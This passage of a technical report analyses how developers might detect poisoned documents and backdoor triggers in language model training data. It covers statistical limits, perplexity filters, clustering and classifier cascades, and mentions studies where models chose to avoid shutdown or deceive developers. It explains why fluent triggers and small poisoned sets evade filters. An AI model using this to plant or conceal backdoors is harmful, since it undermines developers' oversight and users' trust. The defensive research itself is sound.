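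A simple check is to compare the highest clean and poisoned scores. The highest of *n* normal scores is roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above their mean, which is 6.786 for 10 billion clean documents and 3.323 for 250 poisoned ones. The highest poisoned score therefore exceeds the highest clean score when μ is greater than 6.786 − 3.323, which is again 3.46.

Picking out most of the individual poisoned documents is harder and requires *t* > β, or

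μ > √(2 ln(1/π)) = √(2 × 17.50) = 5.92.

About 5.9 standard deviations from its centre, the normal curve has fallen to one 40-millionth of its peak, which matches the prevalence of poisoned documents. Between about 3.5 and 5.9 standard deviations, a developer could therefore learn that the corpus is poisoned but be unable to identify most of the poisoned documents.

These limits are exact only for infinitely large corpora. At 10 billion documents, a shift of 3.46 puts between one and two poisoned documents above a score of 6, along with about ten clean ones, and that excess is too small to notice. A shift of 4.3 puts about 11 poisoned documents above the same score, so 4.3 is a more realistic requirement for reliable detection. The limit for picking out individual documents is more accurate at this size. With a shift of 5.92 and a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags about 165 of the 250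 poisoned documents and 190 clean ones.

Higher criticism is a test that reaches the theoretical boundary without knowing how many documents are poisoned or how far they are shifted. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist pleased to find 11 significant results at the 5 percent level in 250 tests. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin extend this comparison to every possible threshold. They sort the *n* scores by their *p*-values, where each *p*-value is the probability that a clean document scores at least that high, and compute

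√*n* × (*i*/*n* − *p*₍ᵢ₎) / √(*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎))

for each *i*, where *p*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest *p*-value. This is the excess number of flags at that threshold, measured in standard deviations. The largest value over a range of thresholds is the test statistic.

For 250 documents in 10 billion, the method has no theoretical advantage over looking at the highest score alone. The advantage begins when the number of poisoned documents exceeds the fourth root of the corpus size, here about 316. With 10,000 poisoned documents, the two limits fall to 2.1 and 5.3 standard deviations.

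Donoho and Jin warn that, near the detection boundary, the theory may hold only for enormous samples. In one of their examples, 100,000 of 10 billion values are shifted by about 1.5 standard deviations. In theory this should be detectable, but the expected excess is 2.3, and the higher criticism statistic reaches about 2.5 by chance.

### Why web text is less favourable

The normal model is quite favorable to the defender. Under it, the detector with 99 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false positive rate has a shift of 5.4 standard deviations. A threshold of 5.6 would flag about 107 poisoned and 107 clean documents, for a precision of 50 percent. The very low precision calculated earlier would then come mostly from setting the threshold too low.

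This depends on clean documents becoming extremely rare at high scores. Donoho and Jin also analyse the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails (extreme values are more common). Suppose a detector with Laplace scores has the same 99 percent recall and 0.1 percent false positive rate at its initial threshold. Raising the threshold helps at first, but beyond the centre of the poisoned scores, clean and poisoned documents become rarer at the same rate, so the odds never get better than one poisoned document to 1,600 clean ones. The shift needed to detect that poison is present rises to about 8.5 standard deviations, and the shift needed to identify most of the poisoned documents is about 12.4.

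Web text probably has heavy tails under most measures. Perplexity varies widely even among the kinds of clean text that Penedo and colleagues measured, and a corpus also contains part numbers, badly extracted text and other odd but harmless material.

*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that higher criticism also assumes the clean distribution is known. A developer has to estimate it from text that may itself contain poison. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes tests that need only a symmetric clean distribution, but perplexity is unlikely to have one because it has a minimum of 1 and no maximum. A practical detector may also give each document several scores. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to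 perform optimally in that case.

All these calculations assume that poisoned documents score higher than clean ones. If poisoned documents read like ordinary prose, μ may be close to zero for any measure of how strange a text is.

### Looking for groups

So far the detector has judged each document separately, which may underestimate what a defender can do. Poisoned documents have to teach the model the same behaviour, so they must have something in common. Weak evidence about each document can therefore add up across a group.

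Suppose the 250 poisoned documents all contain the same trigger string, which appears nowhere else. A very poor detector flags 10 percent of poisoned documents and 1 percent of clean ones. It should flag about 25 of the documents with the trigger, but only two or three of 250 clean documents that share a harmless string. If the flags are independent, the probability that it flags 25 or more of those clean documents is about 2 in 10¹⁷.

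A developer would have to test a great many strings, but false alarms could still be rare. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, counted 264 billion distinct five-word strings in the English part of several crawls. If each appeared in 250 clean documents, the chance that any would reach 25 flags would be only about 1 in 200,000. In principle, then, a detector that is useless on single documents could find the trigger.

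The calculation fails because false flags cluster on the web. Pages often share a string because they come from the same site or use the same template, and a detector may flag them together for the same reasons. One online shop whose text was badly extracted could easily produce 250 flagged pages with the same phrase. A very large number of harmless groups may therefore look suspicious, even though independent errors would produce almost none.

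Web text contains many recurring strings. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) reports that Google found 1.18 billion five-word sequences that appeared at least 40 times in a trillion words of web text, and 13.6 million distinct words that appeared at least 200 times. The phrase "serve as the individual" appeared 234 times. Some of this repetition is easy to remove. Buck and colleagues found the line "Load more suggestions" 34 million times, and deleting duplicate lines removed about 80 percent of their English text. Ordinary phrases remain after such cleaning, so 250 occurrences of a string are not suspicious in themselves.

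The feature that poisoned documents share may be broader than a single string. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents, and their more effective trigger was a family of file paths. Documents planted to promote a brand may share only a favorable opinion of it, which many sincere authors also hold.

A developer could also look for groups in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each input. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that poisoned examples leave a trace in the covariance of these representations, which describes how the numbers vary together. The method often removed all the poisoned examples, but the trace weakens as poisoned examples become rarer. If a share π of the examples lies *d* standard deviations from the rest in some direction, it adds about π(1 − π)*d*² to the variance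 in that direction. When 5 percent of the examples are poisoned, a distance of 4.6 standard deviations doubles the variance. When 2.5 in 100 million are poisoned, doubling it requires a distance of about 6,300. The method would therefore need to start from a much smaller set of suspect documents.

Poisoned documents can be hard to detect even when they make up a much larger share of the data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering, which groups examples by the model's internal representations of them, on models trained with 5 to 20 percent poisoned code. The poison had no explicit trigger, and the method either missed much of it or discarded large amounts of clean data.

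Methods that examine documents as a group also produce false positives. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters image and text data by looking at relationships among examples. On data with no poison, it removed 5 to 10 percent of the examples in single-source collections and 20 percent of those in a mixed collection. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that looks for influential words that recur across the documents a model retrieves to answer a question. The detector becomes less sensitive when few documents are poisoned, and more prone to false alarms when the retrieved set grows but the threshold stays fixed. It also cannot distinguish agreement among planted documents from agreement among correct ones.

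### Backdoors and natural features

The last difficulty would remain even with unlimited data and computing. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no one can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photos from the ImageNet image collection and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these photos tended to classify images containing a hat as cats. Each altered photo was plausible and correctly labelled, so it had no obvious flaw for a detector to find.

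Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make a model trained on the unmodified ImageNet data classify the whole image as a tennis ball. Adding antlers makes models trained on another image collection more likely to classify an image as a deer. In each case the model has learned a simple rule from a recurring feature, and it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether somebody planted that feature.

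Every defence therefore relies on some assumption. Spectral signatures, for example, assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength through *g*(*k*), the model's average output on examples with a feature after training on exactly *k* others that have it. The strength is

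*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of adding one more example. An effective backdoor must have high strength at some *k*, because the model does not respond to the trigger before poisoning and responds strongly afterwards.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, in eight settings with 1.5 to 10 percent poison. For each setting they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data to estimate how each image affects the others. They then removed the most suspicious images, usually 10 percent of the data, and trained a new model. In one setting with 1.5 percent poison, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 19.9 to 85.1 percent. Spectral signatures reached only 31.0 percent there, but another existing defence did slightly better than the new method.

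The results don't transfer easily to web text. Training 100,000 language models is infeasible, and the scores are not nearly precise enough. In the best setting, a poisoned image outscored a clean one 95.5 percent of the time. At that rate, an average of 450 million clean documents in a corpus of 10 billion would outscore each poisoned one. The assumption is also doubtful for text, since a model may learn the commands of an obscure software library from 250 pages just as quickly as it learns a backdoor from 250 poisoned pages.

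Pichler and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even for a detector that sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, if it doesn't know the attacker's method. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, the training set needed to reach a given error rate grows at least with the square root of that number. There are 10³⁵⁰⁰ possible 700-token documents with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the square root of that, 10¹⁷⁵⁰, is far larger than any real corpus.

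This is a worst-case result, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations. A developer usually knows something about which behaviours would be harmful. For example, text that tells an agent to download and run an unknown program is undesirable in training data, so a developer can delete it without determining whether an attacker or a careless blogger wrote it. This may not work for a false claim or a product recommendation, because deleting everything that resembles the poison would also remove ordinary opinions and honest mistakes.

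## Tests of perplexity filters

Perplexity is an obvious way to look for poison that reads strangely. Researchers have used it to sort whole documents by quality, to rank training examples for inspection, and to find single words that don't belong. Nearly all the tests against poison used small classification or fine-tuning datasets, or documents for a search system. These tests are therefore better evidence of which kinds of poison perplexity can detect than of how often it would wrongly flag clean web documents.

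### Scoring whole documents

CCNet (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) is an early pipeline that turned Common Crawl snapshots into training text. The team trained a small 5-gram language model, which predicts each token from the four before it, on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. They used these models to compute the perplexity of web text, then split each language's text into three equal parts called head, middle and tail, with the lowest-perplexity text in the head.

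The score was a reasonable measure of quality. Word representations trained on the English head scored 77.9 percent on a test of analogies, compared with 62.0 percent for the tail. But the tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as blog comments and specialist forums, so Wenzek and colleagues decided not to remove anything based on this score.

CCNet processed 1.5 billion documents from a single snapshot, so perplexity scoring is feasible at web scale, but it was not tested on poisoned documents. Since the score measures resemblance to Wikipedia, a document that makes a false claim in an encyclopedic style would probably end up in the low-perplexity head.

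### Ranking examples for inspection

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used perplexity to decide which training examples a person should read first. They planted 50 poisoned examples in a set of movie-review sentences to make a classifier label any sentence containing a chosen phrase as positive. The poisoned examples did not contain that phrase, so searching for it would not find them. But many were ungrammatical, which should have made them easy for a perplexity filter to detect.

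The team used GPT-2 small to rank 6,970 training examples by perplexity. On average over three target phrases, the 622 examples with the highest perplexity included only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, about four times as many as a random selection of that size would have included. Complicated but legitimate sentences also scored high, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites".

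A fourfold improvement helps little in a web corpus. If 250 of 10 billion documents were poisoned, a developer using a filter with the same performance would have to read 892 million documents to find 90 of the poisoned ones. If the developer deleted all 892 million instead, an attacker could compensate by planting about 390 documents rather than 250.

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) describes a similar test on SST-2, a movie-review dataset with about 67,000 training examples. Finding 80 percent of the poisoned examples required inspecting roughly 20,000 examples, and one type of trigger might have required inspecting 35,000 to 40,000.

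### Deleting one word at a time

A single odd word has little effect on the perplexity of a long text, but comparing the text with and without the word can expose it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, compute the perplexity *p*₀ of a sentence, then delete each word in turn and compute the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word *i* is

*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ.

A high score means that the sentence becomes much more predictable without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold.

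Suppose somebody inserts the rare word "quoin" into "The kettle began to boil", which had a perplexity of 10 in the earlier example. A model might give the six words of "The kettle began quoin to boil" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.1, 0.000001, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 10⁻¹², so the perplexity is 100. Deleting "quoin" brings the perplexity back to 10, so the word's suspicion score is 90. If ONION deletes "to" instead, "boil" comes straight after "quoin". If the model gives "boil" a probability of 0.001 there, the perplexity rises to about 398 and the score of "to" is about −298.

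Qi and colleagues mainly used ONION to clean the inputs of classifiers that already had a backdoor. They tested it on movie reviews, tweets and news articles, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. Across five attacks, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point.

The method found 76 percent of the trigger words in the movie reviews. However, only 56 percent of the words it deleted from poisoned sentences were triggers, and it deleted at least one word from 29 percent of the clean sentences. Most of the wrongly deleted words were rare. Deleting them did little harm to the classifier, but a developer who discarded every text with a suspicious word would have a false positive rate of 29 percent.

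Qi and colleagues also applied ONION to training data, which is closer to what a pretraining developer would do. They cleaned the poisoned movie reviews before training two classifiers, BERT and an older design called BiLSTM. The table gives attack success rates.

| Trigger | BERT, unfiltered | BERT, filtered | BiLSTM, unfiltered | BiLSTM, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 13.3% | 94.1% | 26.7% |
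| Medium-frequency word | 100% | 19.9% | 96.5% | 50.8% |
| High-frequency word | 93.3% | 16.6% | 58.3% | 46.3% |
| Whole sentence | 100% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 89.8% |

ONION did poorly against the inserted sentence because it deleted only some of the sentence's words, and the classifier learned the rest as a trigger. A pretraining developer could avoid this by discarding the whole document if at least one word in it scored high enough.

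Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, later tested a version of word deletion that removed every word whose deletion lowered the perplexity at all. Rare-word backdoors still succeeded on 80 percent of movie reviews and 88 percent of hate-speech examples, and accuracy on clean text fell by 2.5 and 5 points. This result does not necessarily conflict with the earlier one, because they counted an attack as successful if any one of six triggers worked. Six independent triggers with success rates of only 24 to 30 percent each would produce the same figures.

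Document length is a more serious problem for pretraining data. If "quoin" appears in a 700-token document with a perplexity of 15, deleting it lowers the perplexity by only about 0.24. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag unusual surnames, part numbers and any other equally unexpected word. The method also has to score the text again for every word, which would take a great deal of computation for billions of documents.

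### Fluent triggers and ordinary prose

Word deletion works only if the trigger is out of place. In sentiment-analysis tests, *RAP* (2021) found that ONION defended well against two rare-word attacks but failed when the trigger was a natural sentence, because inserting such a sentence hardly changes the perplexity.

Perplexity filters still miss some triggers when the scoring model is more recent. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2B to score prompts from a dataset of 75,077 examples for training chatbots. Perplexity could filter out rare-word triggers, but prompts scored about the same as clean ones when the trigger was a fixed neutral sentence or a form of paraphrase. Counting repeated word sequences did expose the fixed sentence.

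*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION on several models and attacks. On a news dataset, one attack still succeeded 26 to 50 percent of the time after filtering, depending on the model, and two others succeeded at least 98 percent of the time.

Tests on retrieval show the same contrast between gibberish and fluent text. In these tests, a model looks up documents to answer a question, and an attacker plants documents for it to find. These documents are not training data, but their perplexity is calculated the same way. *MIRAGE* (2025) scored several kinds of planted documents with a Qwen3 model. Documents made by manipulating individual tokens were clear outliers, while fluent ones had the same distribution of scores as clean documents.

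Fluent poison can even have lower perplexity than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found this for planted retrieval documents, *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) for biased answers in fine-tuning data, and *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) for a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, 2 percent of them poisoned. The scoring models and texts differ, so the averages are comparable only within a row.

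| Test | Scoring model | Clean text | Poisoned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, general questions | Llama-2-7B | 29.0 | 12.2 |
| *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* | Gemma2-27B | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 2.96 | 1.93 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 2.63 | 1.75 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 1.53 | 1.28 |

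Chen and colleagues also removed the trigger from the poisoned examples, as ONION would. The average perplexity under Llama3-8B fell only from 1.93 to 1.90, too small a change to identify the trigger.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested perplexity filtering on 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of step-by-step reasoning for fine-tuning. A threshold that caught 15 percent of the poisoned examples also removed 18 percent of the clean ones, so deleting examples at random would have worked about as well.

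### Why poison need not be surprising

A poisoned document has to contain something that a clean model does not already predict, because otherwise the model would learn almost nothing from it. But this is true of any document with new information. A local newspaper's report on who won the mayoral election may have higher perplexity than a poisoned page that recommends one aircraft maker over another. Perplexity cannot separate the two, because it does not depend on whether the text is true or why somebody wrote it.

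The perplexity of clean text also varies widely. In the general-question test in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the clean documents had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted documents had a standard deviation of 2.1. A few clean documents must therefore have had extremely high perplexity. A filter that removed the highest-perplexity documents would mostly have removed clean ones. A strict threshold can also remove a disproportionate amount of text by particular groups of writers.

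In the financial documents studied in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the planted text was more fluent than the clean text, and an ordinary perplexity filter missed all of it. The paper also considers reversing the filter to remove unusually predictable text, which would have discarded the most reliable legitimate passages.

### Normal documents with a gibberish tail

Between these extremes are documents that consist mostly of normal text but end in gibberish. Perplexity depends on the average log probability per token, so the normal part can hide the rest. If a share *g* of the tokens is gibberish, the perplexity of the whole document is

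PPL = *P*ₙ^(1 − *g*) × *P*ᵍ,

where *P*ₙ is the perplexity of the normal part and *P* that of the gibberish.

Suppose the normal part has a perplexity of 15, about the average that Penedo and colleagues measured on ordinary web text, and the gibberish has a perplexity of 1,000. The figure for gibberish is cautious, since *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) cites a minimum above 1,000 for one attack that manipulates tokens.

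| Share of gibberish | Perplexity of the whole document |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 |
| 5% | 18.5 |
| 10% | 22.8 |
| 25% | 42.9 |
| 50% | 122 |

A document that is one-tenth gibberish would have lower perplexity than the average scientific paper measured by Penedo and colleagues (32.3). Even a document that is half gibberish would fall below the average for one of the two sets of tweets (247). A filter that scores whole documents by perplexity can therefore miss gibberish that a reader would notice immediately.

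Scoring short windows separately largely prevents the rest of a document from masking a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose the last 70 tokens of a 700-token document are gibberish, and a filter divides the document into 14 windows of 50 tokens. The last window contains only gibberish and has a perplexity of 1,000, while the one before it contains 20 gibberish tokens and has a perplexity of about 80. The filter can then flag the document by its highest-scoring window.

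*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes a simple version for retrieval. It splits each text into two chunks and compares their perplexities, on the theory that poisoned text is less consistent than clean text. The difference is small if both chunks have equally high perplexity, so the method adds a second test. Two chunks are still rather coarse. Splitting the 700-token document in half gives a perplexity of 15 for the first half and only about 35 for the second.

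*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* narrows the test further, to a few tokens that strongly influence a model. It hides these tokens and measures how well a language model can guess them. The language model gave the hidden tokens an average probability above 40 percent in clean documents and below 15 percent in poisoned ones. The average for poisoned documents was below 1 percent when the method used even fewer tokens. This supports local scoring, but the method is built for retrieval, and it is unclear how a pretraining developer would choose the tokens.

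Scoring windows separately also creates more chances for false alarms. A corpus of 10 billion documents has about 140 billion windows of this size. If one clean window in a million scores as high as gibberish, the filter flags 140,000 of them, and the actual number could be much higher. But a developer could delete these passages, and losing most of them would do little harm.

Windowed scoring would help less against language switching. With a model trained on both languages, perplexity should rise only briefly at the switch, while a model trained only on English would also give high scores to every legitimate bilingual page.

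### Tests on pretraining data

No published test seems to measure both the recall and the false positive rate of a perplexity filter on a corpus of trillions of tokens. In the closest work, Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced curation pipelines on published poisoning attacks and the output of anti-AI tools. But the typical pipeline they describe has no perplexity filter, so survival rates for whole pipelines are weak evidence about how well such a filter would work.

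*Winter Soldier* (2025) used real but small pretraining runs, with models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 5 to 10 billion tokens. The planted text looked like gibberish, and the paper concludes that a perplexity filter could easily remove it. It reports an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2 for the planted text, but gives no figure for clean text. Taken literally, these values are lower than those of much ordinary web text. They may be natural logarithms of perplexity, in which case the minimum would be about 490 and the average about 5,400, and the conclusion would make sense.

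A developer could test how practical windowed scoring is without planting any poison. They could score a large random sample of web text and read the highest-scoring windows to see how much legitimate text a gibberish filter would remove.

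## Tests of trained classifiers and language model judges

Perplexity filters miss fluent poison because they measure only how predictable a text is. A trained classifier can learn to recognise fluent poison if it is given examples. A language model judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether to flag a document, needs only a written description of what to look for.

Developers and researchers use trained classifiers and language model judges to look for low-quality text, text on a named harmful topic, and text meant to change a model's behaviour. These three categories overlap only partly. A virology textbook may be excellent text on a dangerous topic but not be meant to influence language models. A planted page that praises one aircraft maker over another may be well written and on a harmless topic. A quality classifier would probably keep both, while a filter for biological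 weapons would remove only the textbook. Most of the good evidence from pretraining concerns harmful topics, so it is important to know how much of it applies to poisoned documents.

### How a screening cascade works

Running a large language model on every document in a web corpus would be very expensive. A screening cascade therefore first checks every document with a cheaper method, such as a word list or a small classifier, to select candidates. A larger model then reads only the candidates, and the developer deletes those it flags.

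Suppose the cheap stage has recall *r*₁ and false positive rate *f*₁, and the larger model has recall *r*₂ and false positive rate *f*₂ on the documents that reach it. For the whole cascade,

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂.

If the first stage of a cascade flags 98 percent of the target documents and 8 percent of the clean ones, and the larger model then flags 90 percent of the target documents and 1 percent of the clean ones it receives, the cascade has a recall of 88 percent and a false positive rate of 0.08 percent. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, the larger model would process about 800 million and wrongly flag about 8 million. It can correct the first stage's false positives but not its misses, because it receives only the documents that the first stage flags.

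A strong judge can also help build the low-compute stage. The judge labels a sample of documents, and the developer trains a small classifier on those labels and runs it on the whole corpus. Hugging Face made the quality classifier for FineWeb-Edu this way. The small classifier also learns the judge's mistakes.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual tokens. It uses labels from sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many simpler features, to train classifiers that need little compute. Imperfect labels made the filtering less effective, but lowering the classification threshold made up for much of the loss by catching more of the target text, though it also removed more clean text.

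### Filters for harmful topics

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a cascade to keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They started with 15,231 scientific papers on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from each paper and then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if papers on the subject accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, and a document became a candidate if it contained at least two of them. About 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents did.

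The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that classifies text instead of generating it. Most web text does not resemble a scientific paper, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web documents. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Scoring chunks separately avoids the dilution that can hide a short stretch of gibberish when perplexity is computed over a whole document.

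The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on questions about the filtered subject. One version of the test listed four possible answers in the prompt. The other left out the list and counted the model as correct if it assigned the right answer the highest probability of the four. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

| Filter | Harmful topic, answers shown | Harmful topic, answers hidden | Average of four general tests |
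|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The cascade removed about as much knowledge as the word list alone, with no sign of harm to general ability. It added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models learned little about the subject during 10,000 steps of further training on text about it.

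These results are good evidence that filtering can work, but the detection figures behind them are weaker. On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the word list had a recall of 98.2 percent and a precision of 44.0 percent. The web documents all came from text that the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Its recall was therefore tested only on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and nobody knows how many web pages on the subject avoid technical terms.

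The false positive rate also depends heavily on the test set. The published figures imply that the word list flagged about 69 percent of the clean test documents, many of which were ordinary biology papers or web pages that the list had already selected. In the pretraining corpus, it flagged only 8.4 percent of all documents. A developer can't use a test set to predict how many clean documents a filter will remove from a corpus unless the clean documents in both are similar.

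Researchers at Anthropic ran a comparable project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of classifier, including a list of named entities, a simple model based on pairs of adjacent words, a small fine-tuned language model and a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another method used perplexity in a more targeted way, flagging documents that were much more predictable to a "canary" model specialised in harmful text than to an ordinary model.

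The team had no labelled documents, so they had language models write some. The judge had the highest F1 score on these, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.) The judge was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model instead.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues also tried adding the judge as a second filtering step. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data, so the two-step filter failed. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not capture what counts as harmful as well as labelled examples do. A judge's score on synthetic documents is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform on web documents.

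Filtering with the small model alone reduced accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, this removed a third of the advantage over chance, with no significant loss on other tests. The team read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the targeted information, but reading flagged documents cannot reveal what the filter missed.

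In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien writes that the positive results from these two projects are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results on data filtering.

### Removing text about AI

Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggested that developers might also filter out research on how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work, in case models learn to do this by reading about it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader filter. Its word lists covered discussion of AI in general and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and it removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data.

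The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered data, then had them choose between two actions in a series of scenarios. One of the two actions was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a developer. On questions based on articles about AI safety, filtering reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent. On a second set based on textbooks, the share fell from 40 to 22 percent.

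Adding text worked better than removing it. When about 1 percent of the training data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well, misaligned choices fell to 9 percent on the first set and 6 percent on the second, even though the rest of the data was unfiltered. This method doesn't require detection, but it would be hard to use against a backdoor because the added documents would presumably have to include the trigger to show the model how to behave when it appears.

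In the opposite experiment, the team added roughly 7.4 million documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and misaligned choices rose only from 45 to 51 percent on the first set and not at all on the second. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, a response to a specific trigger. A filter that reduces a general tendency by removing many of the documents behind it may therefore still leave far more than enough documents for a backdoor.

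### Why an unknown trigger is harder

The topic filters all began with a description or examples of their target. O'Brien and colleagues could extract a word list from thousands of papers, and Anthropic needed harmful text to train its canary model. A developer who does not know the trigger has no such examples. They could create some by inventing their own backdoors, but a classifier trained on these might learn the peculiarities of the invented documents and miss a real attack that looks different.

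A topic filter can also miss more documents than a poison filter and still be useful. With a stricter threshold, the cascade in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 0.94 percent of about 410 million pretraining documents, or 3.9 million. If those were all the documents on the subject, a filter with 98.2 percent recall would still leave about 70,000. That might be acceptable for a broad topic, where the facts are spread over many documents and each remaining one contains only a few. But the filter would be useless if all 70,000 documents taught the model the same simple rule.

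For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to separate safe from unsafe web text before training. Models trained on the filtered text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text, after both had safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which can emerge without any precise knowledge.

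A backdoor with a rare trigger is closer to a fact in this respect, because the model can learn the connection between trigger and behaviour only from the poisoned documents. Removing nearly all of them should therefore prevent the attack, but they are difficult to find.

Topic filtering does apply to poisoning when a developer can name the behaviour, as with instructions to download and run unknown programs. The developer could then train a classifier on ordinary examples without knowing what trigger an attacker would use. The classifier would have to cover harmless-looking technical prose, which was the more effective poison in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments.

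### Tests on poisoned fine-tuning data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) tested several detectors on poison that contained no harmful topic or gibberish. The attack targets companies that fine-tune a model on conversations that users contribute. The attacker contributes examples that make the fine-tuned model more likely to repeat other people's questions. Each example reads like an ordinary exchange about mathematics, so a reader would have little reason to object to it.

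The test data contained 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples. Three of the detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, look for texts that differ from the rest of a collection. Furukawa and Oprea ran each on the instructions alone, the responses alone and both together. They also used a language model to judge each complete example on relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities. The table gives recall.

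| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language model judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% |

Five of the ten settings detected no poison. The highest recall, 40 percent for DATE, is probably an artefact of removing duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors. DATE flagged roughly 100 instructions with a precision of 2 percent, so about two flags were correct. A recall of 40 percent then implies that only about five distinct poisoned instructions were left to find.

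CVDD on the responses was the best setting, with a precision of 36.9 percent. It wrongly flagged roughly 1.3 percent of the clean examples, which would be about 130 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion. At its recall, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get past the filter would have to plant about 410, which is little extra work. Even this result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the team set all three anomaly detectors to flag 2 percent of the examples, the true share of poison, which a developer would not know.

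The judge did no better than chance. Its precision was 1.7 percent, which implies that it flagged about 4.7 percent of the clean examples and 4.1 percent of the poisoned ones. This result is weak evidence against judges in general, since the judge's criteria concerned the quality and safety of each example and did not describe the attack. A stronger test would tell the judge exactly how the attack works. But a developer screening for unknown poison would have to rely on similarly general criteria, and most of the poisoned examples met those criteria.

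### Looking for shared patterns in images and text

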